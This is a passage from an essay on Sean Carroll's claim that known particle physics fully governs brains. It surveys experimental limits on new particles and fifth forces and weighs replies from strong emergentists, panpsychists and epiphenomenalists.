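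That figure is out of date. To turn their counts into rates, the LEP teams had to know how intensely the beams had collided, which they inferred from the number of electrons and positrons that glanced off each other at small angles. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) identified a disturbance between the beams that the teams had not allowed for, which had biased this measure by almost 0.1 per cent. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, then recalculated how often the glancing collisions should occur. Their revised figure is 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which is half a standard error below three, compared with about two for the old figure.

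The correction removed a small puzzle but left slightly more room for an unknown particle. The value two standard errors above the count of neutrino types rose from 3.0004 to 3.011. At the new value, an unknown particle could account for about one per cent as many Z decays as a single type of neutrino does.

From the older figure, Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, half the mass of the Z, interacts with known matter as strongly as neutrinos do. The count alone doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the LEP teams counted decays of the Z, and a particle that interacts with electrons through a different carrier might rarely appear in those decays. Crossing symmetry implies that colliders can still make such a particle, and physicists look for it in collisions where energy seems to go missing. The limits from these searches depend on the carrier's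 properties, so no single number covers every case.

The gap is unlikely to matter for brains, because a neutrino-like particle would interact with them too rarely to affect them. About 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom in the body. An equally common particle would have to interact more than two billion times as readily to hit one atom per second.

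X might also be too heavy for colliders to produce. In that case it must be rare, because astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there is, and the total mass of X could not exceed that amount. Carroll calculates that if each particle has a mass of 10¹¹ eV, the solar system contains at most about three per litre, so a brain would contain at most about four at any moment.

### Limits on a fifth force

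Some particles may interact too weakly for anyone to detect them one at a time and still produce a noticeable force in bulk. Gravity is like this. No one has detected a single graviton, the particle that should carry gravity, but the whole Earth's pull is obvious. Physicists call any further force of this kind a fifth force, and usually look for it as a correction to the gravitational energy of two masses:

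V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + αe^(−r/λ))

The number α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is its range, beyond which it quickly fades. A lighter force-carrying particle gives a longer range. A particle with a mass of about 0.2 eV gives a range of one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre.

Carroll gives rough limits for four ranges, drawing largely on a 2009 review. The limits are far smaller relative to electromagnetism than relative to gravity, because the electric force between two protons is about 10³⁶ times as strong as the gravitational force between them.

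| Range of the force | Maximum strength relative to gravity | Maximum strength relative to electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³⁹ |
| 0.1 millimetre | 1 | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

Comparing a fifth force with the electric force between two bare protons makes it look too weak, because cells are nearly neutral and most of the electric forces between them cancel. It is fairer to compare it with the forces that actually move ions. The electric field across a nerve cell's membrane pushes a sodium ion with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If two cells weigh a nanogram each and are 0.1 millimetres apart, the gravity between them is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷ newtons. A new force as strong as gravity would be some 300 trillion times weaker than the push on the ion. The limit on a new force is much looser at one micrometre, but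 even a force at that limit would attract two specks of tissue, each a micrometre across and a micrometre apart, about 30 million times more weakly than the membrane pushes the ion.

Experimenters have since tightened most of these limits. At the longer ranges they use a torsion balance, a hanging object that even a very weak force can twist. In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020) hung a patterned platinum disk from an 83-centimetre fibre above a rotating patterned disk. As the patterns moved past each other, gravity twisted the upper disk back and forth. A thin metal foil between the disks blocked electric forces. The disks were as close as 52 micrometres. Newton's law fitted the data very well, and the team concluded that any new force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 micrometres.

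*CP-violating axion interactions in effective field theory* (2022) lists limits from a similar balance with tungsten plates. A new force with a range of 0.1 millimetres can be at most 0.026 times as strong as gravity, a much tighter limit than Carroll's. At 1 millimetre the limit is 0.0014, close to his.

Below a micrometre, searches for new forces are complicated by the Casimir force, an attraction between nearby surfaces that comes from quantum fluctuations in empty space. To cancel its effect, Chen, Tham and colleagues (2014), in *Stronger limits on hypothetical Yukawa interactions in the 30-8000 nm range*, held a gold-coated sphere above a rotating disk with alternating sections of gold and silicon beneath a layer of gold. The Casimir force depends mainly on the surface, so it was the same over every section. A force that depended on mass would also act on the material beneath the gold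 layer, and so would pull harder over the gold sections, which are denser. They found no such difference, and improved the earlier limits on such a force by up to a factor of a thousand.

The best recent limits at short ranges come from neutron stars. Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues (2025), in *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling*, reasoned that if protons and neutrons emitted a new light particle, old neutron stars would lose energy and cool too fast. They compared computer models with the measured ages and brightness of five such stars and found no sign of extra cooling. For ranges from a few nanometres to a fraction of a micrometre, this limits the force carried by such a particle to about 4 × 10¹⁰ times the strength of gravity, or 3 × 10⁻²⁶ times that of electromagnetism. Uncertainty about nuclear matter could shift the limit by a factor of two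 or three, which hardly matters here.

The weakest entry in Carroll's list is for atomic distances, where the chemistry of the brain takes place. A force with a millionth of the strength of electromagnetism, acting between two particles 0.1 nanometres apart, would have an energy about 2,000 times smaller than that of thermal motion at body temperature. This margin is comfortable but not overwhelming, and measurements of light from simple atoms and molecules have greatly widened it. *Quantum control of molecules for fundamental physics* puts the limit from a charged hydrogen molecule at about 10⁻¹¹ of the strength of electromagnetism, which makes the energy some 200 million times smaller than that of thermal motion. For a force between electrons and protons that reaches well beyond the atom, *Effects of the long-range neutrino-mediated force in atomic phenomena* (2022) gives a limit of 9.2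 × 10⁻¹³ from ordinary hydrogen.

These measurements have weaknesses. Potvliege (2024), in *Spectroscopy of light atoms and bounds on physics beyond the standard model*, points out that a fifth force could have distorted the same data that physicists use to determine basic quantities in the calculation, so they must work out those quantities again. Some of the data also disagree. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Constraints on Yukawa-type New Forces from the Lamb Shift in Muonic Hydrogen*, found that one common method, which compares two energy levels of an atom, cannot detect a force with a range of about 0.1 nanometres because it shifts both levels equally. Physicists therefore need several methods to cover the atomic scale.

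*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) surveys these searches and reports no confirmed new force, with tighter limits over much of the range from millimetres down to subatomic distances.

### The muon discrepancy

One measurement, of the muon's magnetism, has suggested for two decades that the Core Theory might be incomplete. The muon is a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron, and both act as tiny magnets. The muon's magnetism is about 0.1 per cent stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts, because of brief quantum fluctuations in the surrounding fields. All kinds of particles that interact with the muon contribute to this excess, including any undiscovered ones. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) therefore presents the comparison between theory and experiment as a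 test of whether the Standard Model is complete.

The experiment, at Fermilab, measured the excess to 127 parts per billion. Combining its result with that of an earlier experiment at Brookhaven gives 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, in units of 10⁻¹¹. Theorists disagree about what the Standard Model predicts. The hardest part to calculate is the contribution of quarks, which they either infer from collisions between electrons and positrons or compute on supercomputers. A 2025 review by an international group of theorists relied on the supercomputer results and found no significant discrepancy. Narison (2026), in *Muon and Tau Anomalies*, used collision data and found that the measured value is too high by 86 in the same units, with an uncertainty of about 41. Depending on which estimates he uses, the gap is between 2.1 and 3.5 standard errors, short of the five that particle physicists usually require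 for a discovery. He also notes that the supercomputer results disagree with one another, which casts doubt on their average.

Even if the gap is real, it is only about one part in a billion of the muon's magnetism. Muons last about two millionths of a second, and ordinary matter contains hardly any. For this reason, *Neutron Star Bounds on Muonic Fifth Forces from Picometer to Meter Scales* (2026) uses neutron stars to look for forces on muons. A new particle that caused the gap would be a major discovery, but Carroll already expects physicists to find new particles. He claims that they will not need them to explain what happens in a brain.

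### What Carroll does not claim

Carroll does not think physics is nearly finished or that a theory of everything is close. Dark matter alone shows that particle physics is incomplete, and he suspects that quantum field theory is the wrong framework at the deepest level. He also does not think that knowing the laws of particles explains psychology or economics. He offers good reasons for his conclusion but says that proving it would be impossible.

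The claim is also limited to direct influence. Unknown physics can still affect everyday life indirectly. A reader of his blog post *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* gave the example of a physicist who has a beer because she has found a new particle. Another reader replied that the particle leads to the beer through detectors, screens and light, all of which the Core Theory covers. The motion of the physicist's arm as she lifts the glass can be explained without the new particle.

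### What the argument assumes

The first step, that the laws of everyday life form an effective field theory, depends on a result associated with the physicist Steven Weinberg. A theory should look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, treats widely separated collisions as independent, and describes particles at those energies. This should hold even if the theory's basic ingredients are strings or grains of space. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem", because physicists believe it without a rigorous proof. Carroll adds that the explicit arguments for it work only when fields are close to their values in empty space, which excludes black holes but not brains. He accepts that any of the assumptions could be false, though experimenters have tested them to great accuracy.

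Some readers of the blog post thought this depended on too many assumptions. One drew an analogy with photosynthesis, in which quantum effects may play a part. Scientists who knew chemistry but not quantum mechanics could have studied leaves for centuries and assumed that the process was merely complicated, without suspecting that they were missing any physics. The reader suggested that biologists today might likewise be missing some further theory.

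This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that biologists have found nothing strange, but it is less effective against Carroll, who relies on the structure of a theory that physicists have tested outside biology. The imaginary chemists would also have seen quantum effects elsewhere, for example in the colours of light from heated gases. For the analogy to work, the new physics would have to leave traces in living things and almost nowhere else.

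Carroll lists three loopholes that could allow something like this. Locality might fail, so that a force depends on how particles are arranged and appears in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. The collapse of quantum states might not be as random as the Born rule implies. Or the world might not be entirely physical.

The third possibility raises a problem with the argument itself. Carroll says that he presumes the world is physical, and that otherwise "all bets are off". His definition of the laws underlying everyday life already includes this assumption, since it says they are whatever rules at the level of particles suffice to account for everyday phenomena. An interactionist would deny that any such rules exist, because interactionists think that rules about particles cannot fully account for the effects of everyday phenomena such as deciding to get a drink. Yet in his paper on consciousness,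 Carroll writes that modern physics provides evidence for the completeness of physics. If the argument starts by assuming that everything is physical, it cannot give an interactionist much reason to accept completeness.

However, much of the evidence does not depend on this assumption. The platinum disks and the colliding electrons would have responded to anything that pushes on matter in general, whether or not it counts as physical. If souls exerted a force on all electrons that was strong enough to matter in a brain, physicists would have found it. The measurements rule out non-physical causes of this kind as firmly as they rule out a physical fifth force.

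Collider experiments are very weak evidence against a non-physical cause that acts only in brains, because none of them has tested a conscious brain. To exclude such a cause, Carroll needs the further premise that particles in brains obey the same equation as particles elsewhere. This premise is weaker than assuming that the world is entirely physical, and an epiphenomenalist could accept it. But interactionists deny it, so it needs independent evidence about how well physical laws carry over from simple systems to complex ones.

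Carroll's argument leaves interactionists with more to explain. They could once say that the mind moves matter in some way physicists had not yet studied. Physicists now have a specific equation for the matter in brains, and Carroll asks anyone who thinks it fails there to say which part changes, by how much, and what then happens to conservation of energy and unitary evolution. An answer would also give experimenters something definite to look for.

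## The reply that complex wholes add powers to known physics

In *Putting Consciousness First*, the philosopher Philip Goff answers Carroll without changing any part of the equation. Goff defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and one version of panpsychism includes strong emergence. On that version, the Core Theory may completely describe what particles and fields do by their own powers, but a conscious brain as a whole has further powers, and the two sets of powers together determine what happens.

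Goff accepts that the calculator in the forecast test, working from the Core Theory alone, would then get some answers wrong, and Carroll would say the same. They disagree about whether the Core Theory would need changing.

### Laws with an unwritten exception

A dropped nail normally falls, but a strong magnet overhead can make it fly up instead. The law of gravity is still true in this case, because it gives the nail's weight correctly and the magnet supplies another force. Goff treats all of physics this way in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*. He follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who holds that physical laws describe what will happen if nothing else interferes. On this view, a brain that moved an ion by an emergent power would not break any law, because it would be interfering.

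Goff says that such a power would have to change probabilities. Suppose the Born rule gives a 90 per cent chance that he will water his plant. Among a million exact duplicates of him, about 900,000 should then water theirs, and repeating the experiment should give the same proportion. Goff thinks the proportion would not be so steady if the decision were really up to each duplicate. In his view, quantum chance leaves no more room for free choice than strict determinism does, and free choice would require influences that the Born rule leaves out.

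The comparison with the nail makes this view look slightly stronger than it is. Newton's second law does not specify which forces exist, so it leaves room for a magnet. The Core Theory equation goes from one complete quantum state to a later one and has no unspecified term for further influences, so Goff has to interpret it as having an unstated exception. Physicists do interpret narrower theories that way. The theory of electrons and light cannot account for radioactive nuclei that emit electrons, because the weak force causes those decays, and nobody calls the theory false for that reason. But physicists responded by writing the weak force into a larger equation, which is now part of the Core Theory.

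### Forces that need the right arrangement

The idea that wholes have their own powers is much older than quantum field theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces British emergentism from John Stuart Mill through Samuel Alexander and C. Lloyd Morgan to Broad. Fritzman (2024) explains Broad's demanding test in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*. A whole's new property is emergent if it cannot be deduced even by someone who has studied the parts in isolation and in every other whole to which they belong.

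The philosopher Brian McLaughlin later gave the name "configurational forces" to the forces that this picture requires. With ordinary electric forces, the push on particle A from particles B and C is the sum of two pushes, one from each. A configurational force adds a third term:

force on A = push from B + push from C + push from the arrangement ABC

The last term is zero unless the three particles form the right pattern, so no experiment on pairs would reveal it. McLaughlin argued that such forces are coherent and consistent with the general laws of motion, and that British emergentism failed for lack of evidence. Broad had thought that chemical compounds might behave in ways that nobody could deduce from their elements, but in 1927, two years after his book appeared, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms.

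Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong revived the idea in 2005 with an account of how emergence unfolds over time. Once the particles in a developing brain reach the right kind of organisation, they cause a new state of the whole. That state and the particles then jointly cause what happens next. Because each step takes time, the whole never has to act on the particles at the same instant that they are producing it. The particles always had a disposition to produce the new state, but it stayed latent until they were in the right surroundings.

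Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, defines a strongly emergent feature as one that depends on a physical state but has at least one power that the state lacks. However, a brain state that produces a decision seems to have, indirectly, every power that the decision has, so the decision seems to add nothing new. Wilson replies that the brain state has the new power only because of an additional fundamental interaction, comparable to electromagnetism or the weak force, that begins to operate at a certain level of organisation. This reply makes strong emergence a recognisable kind of physical hypothesis, and physicists would ask what equation describes the interaction, as they would for any new one.

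### Masses and charges that depend on the situation

Carroll supplies a sketch on his opponents' behalf. The rates of all the chemical processes in a brain depend on the masses of its particles and on their electric charges. He writes these as quantities that could vary with the wider situation, S:

m → m(S), q → q(S)

S might include mental features, or it might be a measure of how a physical system is organised. Carroll mentions integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number meant to measure how conscious it is. If S were that number, an electron would have its usual mass in a rock but a slightly different mass in a brain with a high enough number.

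Carroll remarks that such changes would, on the face of it, violate the conservation of energy and momentum. If waking up made each of the brain's roughly 4 × 10²⁶ electrons heavier by one part in a million, then by *E = mc²* the brain would need about 35 million extra joules, roughly the energy in four days' food. The change would also have almost no effect, because the energies that hold electrons in atoms would shift by only one part in a million.

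Changing the charge of particles would have even larger effects. If the electrons' charge grew by one part in a million and the protons' charge stayed the same, the brain would have a net charge of about 70 coulombs, with an electrostatic energy several times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. To prevent this, the two charges would have to change by exactly the same amount. An emergentist could avoid these absurd results by supposing that the law affects only a few ions at critical places in nerve cells, or that a store of mental energy makes up the difference, but either addition makes the law more complicated.

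### Kent's gliders

In *Toy Models of Top Down Causation*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) built simple models in which a whole affects its parts by a definite rule. The models use a row of cells, each on or off. A cell will be off at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, if all three are off, or if only its left neighbour is on. Otherwise it will be on. This rule, known as rule 110, produces a repeating background that Kent calls the ether, and patterns that travel through it, called gliders, like those in the Game of Life. When two gliders collide, they can produce different gliders.

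Kent then allows a small probability that one cell takes the wrong value at a single moment, with every cell in a certain region equally likely to be affected. An error far from any glider usually causes a few ripples that die out. An error near a glider can destroy the glider or turn it into something else. Kent tried flipping each of 21 cells between two gliders that were about to collide. In six cases, the gliders that eventually emerged were the same as without the error. In three others, the collision left a particular single glider.

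So far the cells determine everything except the error. Kent now adds a law about gliders, which multiplies the probability of each final state by a weight, *w*:

new probability = C × w × old probability

The constant *C* makes the probabilities add up to one. In one version, *w* is 1 if the original gliders survive and 0 if they don't. Errors that would destroy a glider then never happen, but errors elsewhere still do. In another version, *w* is 1 only for one chosen result of a collision. If an error were certain to hit one of the 21 cells, the single glider would normally appear three times in 21. With the new law, it would appear every time.

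Kent suggests thinking of the gliders as physical systems with an elementary form of consciousness. The first version protects experiences from noise in the underlying matter. The second gives consciousness its own rules, which override the ordinary behaviour of the cells when the two conflict. Kent is partly motivated by the evolutionary argument that if experience did not affect behaviour, its close fit with what helps animals survive would be an astonishing coincidence.

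The models show that strong emergence can be precise and consistent. Rule 110 itself never changes. An investigator who studied only the ether would measure the error rate correctly, find every cell equally prone to error, and have no reason to suspect a further law, but would make wrong forecasts for cells near a glider. Particle physicists could be in the same position about brains.

Kent himself says that his models leave out most realistic features of the world, that scientists generally consider theories of this type unlikely, and that there is no physical evidence that the known laws fail in the brain. The models also need an element of chance for the gliders to act on. In real physics, that chance would most naturally come from the Born rule, which Kent's law would have to override wherever the right structures appeared.

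### Locality and the nearly empty brain

Carroll calls strong emergence and effective field theory "entirely incompatible", mainly because of locality. An ion in a nerve cell behaves differently from one in a rock, but only because the electric field at its position is different. He writes in his blog post *Consciousness and Downward Causation* that if all the fields at that point are the same, the larger context is "utterly irrelevant". A law that depends on S would allow two ions with identical fields at their positions to move differently because one of them was in a conscious brain.

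This reply raises the question of how the state of a whole brain could make a difference at the position of one ion. A new field might carry the influence, but a field that pushes on ordinary matter would be subject to the experimental limits on new particles and forces. The emergentist could say that the new field pushes on matter only in brains. But its strength would then depend on S, which would raise the same question about the field.

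The alternative is that the whole brain acts on the ion directly. Kent shows that this need not conflict with relativity, which forbids influences that travel faster than light. In his models, the chance of an error seems to depend on where distant gliders are at the same moment. But their earlier positions determine their current ones, so the law can use the earlier positions, from which a signal slower than light has had time to arrive. The delay would be negligible in a head, because light crosses 15 centimetres in half a billionth of a second, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. However, Kent has to suppose that something unspecified carries the information, and his argument does not remove the conflict with locality.

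Carroll doesn't object to context-dependent laws in general. Some bacteria switch genes on when enough other bacteria are nearby, and each can do this because it has internal machinery that responds to its surroundings and stores the result. Nuclear physics has a similar case in tritium, whose nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. The forces between pairs of these particles are slightly too weak to account for the nucleus, so physicists add a force that acts only among three particles. This configurational force is much like Broad's, but it arises because protons and neutrons contain quarks that can shift when a third particle comes close. Electrons, as far as anyone knows, have no parts that could respond this way.

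Carroll adds an argument from density. Perhaps field theory fails when a great many particles come together, and a brain has about 10²⁷ of them. Particle physicists often use the Compton wavelength of the electron, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, as a natural unit of length. A brain has a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres, which is about 10³² cubes of that size:

10²⁷ particles ÷ 10³² cubes = 10⁻⁵ particles per cube

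Only one cube in 100,000 would contain a particle, so by this standard a brain is "practically empty space". The result depends heavily on the unit. Dividing the brain equally among its particles gives each particle a cube about 10⁻⁸ centimetres across, the size of an atom, so the brain is full by the standards of chemistry.

Even with Carroll's unit, the calculation refutes only the idea that crowding particles together makes the theory fail. That idea was already implausible, since 1,260 cubic centimetres of water contain about as many particles as a brain, and nobody expects the theory to fail there. Emergentists think the particles' organisation matters, and the calculation doesn't test this because it gives the same answer for a living brain and a dead one.

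The locality argument is much better, but Carroll concedes that particle physicists usually study a few particles at a time, so laws that start only in complex collections "are not necessarily ruled out by data we currently have". He argues that physicists have no reason of their own to expect such laws and would have to give up a very successful principle to accept them. That justifies giving such laws a low initial probability, but it isn't experimental evidence against them. Someone who is already convinced that known physics cannot account for experience will start from a higher probability.

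### Could the link between scales break?

An emergentist might doubt that small-scale laws determine large-scale ones at all, rather than propose a new force. In *10 misconceptions about free will* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that there was no known example of strong emergence and no theory of how it could work, "not even an untested one". But four years later, she described a possible loophole in an essay called *The Case for Strong Emergence*.

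The loophole concerns how physicists get from small-scale laws to large-scale ones. The numbers in a field theory change with the energy of the process. The strength of electromagnetism, for example, is about 1/137 in an atom and about 1/128 in collisions at 10¹¹ eV, because fluctuations in the surrounding fields partly hide an electron's charge from a distance. Physicists calculate this change step by step from one scale to the next. Hossenfelder pointed out that the calculation might reach a singularity, a point at which the equations stop giving an answer. The small-scale laws would then fail to determine the large-scale ones, and large-scale behavior could depend on something new.

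In a 2018 blog post, *Sabine Hossenfelder attempts to find real free will*, the biologist Jerry Coyne calls the idea weird and unconvincing, and adds that Hossenfelder herself didn't seem convinced. Physics provides better reasons for doubt. The simplest formula for the strong nuclear force does become infinite, at an energy of a few times 10⁸ eV, but this results from an approximation. Physicists who solve the full equations on supercomputers get the right mass for the proton, so the laws on one side of the apparent gap determine what happens on the other. Electromagnetism, which matters far more in a brain, has no such infinity at low energies. Below about 5 × 10⁵ eV its strength hardly changes, because no charged particle is lighter than the electron. Hossenfelder's gap is mathematically possible, but nobody has found one between the tested energies and those in nerve cells.

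By 2020 Hossenfelder had returned to her earlier view. In *What is emergence?* (2020), she says that strong emergence implies objects whose behaviour conflicts with the Standard Model. When a reader mentioned high-temperature superconductors, which physicists cannot yet explain, she replied that the Standard Model is still a theory of these materials because it describes the particles they consist of. She called it "entirely irrelevant" whether anyone can derive their superconductivity from the model.

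George Ellis, a cosmologist who defends strong emergence, disputes this kind of argument in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020). He notes that solid-state physicists often cannot calculate from the underlying theory and have to build a new model as if they didn't know it. This is true, but it shows only a limit on what people can calculate, and Broad's archangel has no such limit. Ellis also cites a finding that some effective field theories appear local at low energies but are actually non-local. To challenge Carroll's argument, he would need evidence that the Core Theory is one of them.

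Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, more radically challenges most scientists' assumption that small-scale behaviour determines large-scale behaviour and never the reverse. Adlam argues that the calculation connecting the scales is reversible, except at special points where the numbers stop changing. If physicists can calculate in both directions, the mathematics doesn't show which scale is more basic, and small-scale behaviour might result from constraints on larger scales. Other philosophers dispute this reversibility, because one way of doing the calculation averages over fine detail and seems to lose it permanently.

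Adlam states that her conclusion would not prevent mental events from being reducible to physical ones, and reversibility does not help emergentists. If each scale determines the other, the small-scale laws leave nothing open for the large-scale laws to settle. A brain could have new powers only if the small-scale laws did leave something open, as they would with Hossenfelder's broken link between scales.

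### Carroll and Parola's classification

Carroll and Parola try to classify kinds of emergence without using words like "novel" and "surprising", which depend on the observer. Their basic test compares two ways of predicting something. To predict the Earth's position next month, one could follow every atom and then average their positions, or average first and follow only the Earth's centre of mass. A large-scale description is emergent if both methods give the same answer, at least approximately and in suitable conditions. They then ask how the large-scale things relate to the small-scale parts.

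| Kind of emergence | Relation of the whole to its parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0, featureless | The underlying state need not divide into parts | Classical motion from a quantum state |
| Type 1a, direct | Each large thing consists of particular small things, by a simple formula | The pressure of a gas |
| Type 1b, incompressible | As above, but only a long list can say which arrangements count | A glider in the Game of Life |
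| Type 2, nonlocal | The parts determine the whole, but large-scale things or influences are spread across many parts | A treaty between countries |
| Type 3, augmented | The whole has extra variables that the parts do not determine | A mind with states of its own |

Most Type 2 cases, such as the treaty, don't conflict with the Core Theory. But Type 2 also includes the version of the σ law from the forecast test in which the new influence depends only on how the particles are arranged. Under that law, electrons in a brain would depart from known physics, and an observer might think the mind was pushing them. Carroll and Parola call this "counterfeit downward causation" because a full account of the small parts would include the new influence.

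They classify Type 2 as weak emergence and only Type 3 as strong. Broad's configurational forces would therefore be weakly emergent, even though most emergentists have wanted exactly such forces and the known laws of particles don't determine them. The label depends on whether a special law for brain-like arrangements counts as one of the laws governing the parts, which is the loophole Chalmers warned about.

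Type 3 needs variables that belong to the whole. Carroll points out in his paper on consciousness that if individual electrons had an extra mental state, such as "happy" or "sad", they would collide with each other at different rates, which experiments rule out. These experiments would not rule out a variable that exists only when a brain does, but the law governing it would still have to avoid runaway instabilities and respect the conservation laws as closely as experiments require.

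### Adding and modifying

If an ion in a brain did not behave as the Core Theory predicts, Goff would say that the brain had added to the theory, while Carroll and Hossenfelder would say that the theory was wrong or needed modifying. Carroll insists that new context-dependent behaviour would violate what physicists expect and would be "not a supplement". This leaves open whether any observation could distinguish a supplement from a violation.

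Suppose the Core Theory gives a probability of 0.36 that a certain sodium ion will be inside a nerve cell, and that in a conscious brain the true probability is 0.40. One theorist keeps the Core Theory and adds a law of neurobiology that raises the probability by 0.04. Another changes the equations of physics by adding a term that is zero outside brains and has the same effect inside them. Both predict 0.40 in the brain and 0.36 in a dish, and they agree about every other ion, so no experiment could favour one over the other.

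The same holds if the whole has variables of its own, since either theorist can include them. The two then disagree only about which thing has the power. The philosopher Elanor Taylor raised a related point, which Fritzman calls the collapse problem. Whenever parts combine to produce a new property, each part can be said to have had the power to produce it in that combination. The brain's power to move the ion can then be redescribed as the ion's power to move that way in a brain. Fritzman thinks strong emergence can survive this objection, but the ion would move the same way whether or not it does.

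Carroll and Parola themselves come close to Goff's wording when they write that, in their Type 2 cases, one can say the small-scale theory was "simply incomplete, rather than incorrect". But when a reader asked Hossenfelder whether a new collective law might show only that physicists don't yet have all the fundamental laws, she answered that if the effect conflicts with the Standard Model's predictions, the Standard Model is wrong. Her answer is correct if those predictions are meant to cover everything particles do, but Goff denies that they are.

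Goff's wording makes clear that the Core Theory could be exactly right in every experiment on small systems, so its successes there don't count directly against him. But a modified theory whose new term is zero in small systems has the same advantage. Goff also argues that physicists' low expectations are beside the point, because strong emergence would be "a new neuro-biological theory kicking in" and we should look for it in neurobiology. He may be right about where to look, but the expectations still apply, because a neurobiological law that moved an ion would break locality just as a physical law would.

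In a November 2024 podcast episode, Carroll recalls asking Goff in a debate whether his view requires changing the known laws of physics, and says Goff replied that he didn't have to answer. Goff is more definite in his written reply. He says that the forecast fails if there is strong emergence and succeeds otherwise, and that which of these is true is an open empirical question. But he doesn't say which arrangements of matter produce the new powers, or how far those powers would move an ion.

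## Views on which consciousness changes nothing that physics predicts

Goff also defends a version of panpsychism without strongly emergent powers, on which physics correctly predicts what every ion in a brain does. Several other views of consciousness have the same consequence. Their defenders accept that physics is complete, but they deny that experience weakly emerges from what physicists describe, because they think no one could deduce what it is like to see red from any amount of information about fields and charges.

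### Where these views put experience

Epiphenomenalists hold that physics alone doesn't explain why one pattern of nerve activity feels like pain and another like the taste of mint, so they need something else to connect the brain to experience. Chalmers suggests additional basic laws that pair physical states with experiences. He compares this to the nineteenth century, when physicists accepted electromagnetism as basic. The comparison is loose, because electric charges move things and Chalmers's laws need not affect how anything moves. If the laws let the brain affect experience but not the reverse, the result is epiphenomenalism. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, calls this a serious option but does not endorse it. Balog, in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* (1999), objects that such laws would tie very complex physical states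 to apparently simple experiences, unlike any law that scientists know of.

Russellian monists point out that physicists know how strongly two electrons repel each other at any distance, but not what charge is apart from such behaviour. In Goff's version, charge is a very basic form of experience. He compares physicists to people who play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

On this view, an electron has no extra property, so its motion doesn't change. Clark (2021) objects in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism* that nobody has observed experience in particles or seen it combine into anything like a human mind. This is true, but the view doesn't predict that anyone would observe either.

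The Core Theory predicts that the sodium ion in the earlier example will be found inside the nerve cell with probability 0.36. Physicalism, epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism all predict the same probability, so confirming it would not help anyone choose between them. A result of 0.40 would count equally against all three.

### Electrons with moods

The collision experiments that Carroll cites against "happy" and "sad" electrons bear on some versions of panpsychism. An electron has two spin states, and so does a positron. When physicists calculate how often a collision produces these particles, they add up the contributions from all the states the particles could be in. If the particles also had moods, there would be more states to add up, and the predicted rates would change.

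The moods would cause this trouble even if they exerted no force, because the calculation depends on how many states there are. The same problem arises in chemistry. Two electrons in an atom cannot share the same state, so the lowest orbital holds two electrons, one for each spin. If electrons also had two possible moods, it would hold four, and every element heavier than helium would behave differently.

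The argument works only if an electron's mood can vary while its physical state stays the same. If all electrons are always happy, or if spin up is one experience and spin down another, there are no extra states to count. Carroll accepts this. Goff avoids the argument because he identifies each physical property with a form of experience. Epiphenomenalists also avoid it if, under their laws, a brain's physical state determines its experiences. A panpsychist could keep moods that vary independently of physical state by saying that they are not quantum states and so don't enter the calculation, but Carroll replies that it is then unclear what they are.

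Carroll also doubts that charge can be a form of experience, because an electron's charge never changes and experiences do. Goff answers in *Putting Consciousness First* that human experience changes because the brain does, and that a very simple mind could have a single unchanging experience.

### Two worlds with the same equations

Carroll's main argument against these views reverses the zombie argument, a well-known argument against physicalism, and doesn't use any measurement. A zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way but has no experience. The zombie argument's premises are that we can conceive of such creatures without contradiction, that whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, and that if zombies are possible, the physical facts don't guarantee experience. The conclusion is that experience must be something more than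 physical.

Carroll thinks people underestimate how similar zombies would be to us. In his view, zombies would cry at funerals, laugh with puppies and insist that they were conscious, and a zombie Goff would have written the same book on panpsychism.

In a blog post, Carroll, in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, uses this to argue for physicalism:

1. Imagine two worlds. P-world contains only physical stuff, and Ψ-world is fundamentally based on consciousness. Matter in both obeys the Core Theory exactly.
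2. Someone in Ψ-world says, "I have conscious experience." Saying this is a physical event, in which lips move and air vibrates.
3. The Core Theory explains that event from an earlier arrangement of particles in the speaker's brain and body.
4. The same arrangement exists in P-world, so the speaker's double there says the same words for the same physical reasons.
5. Non-physical consciousness does nothing to explain the words in P-world, so it does nothing to explain them in Ψ-world either.
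6. The words are therefore no evidence that the speaker lives in Ψ-world.
7. Introspection is no better, because the double also looks inward, reports an inner life and, according to believers in zombies, is wrong.

The sixth step is easy to express as a calculation. A piece of evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give it:

odds after = odds before × P(report in Ψ-world) / P(report in P-world)

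The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Carroll sees no other reason to prefer Ψ-world. He is arguing against the extra ingredient, and he thinks people in P-world would have experience without it, since he regards experience as a higher-level description of what physical stuff does.

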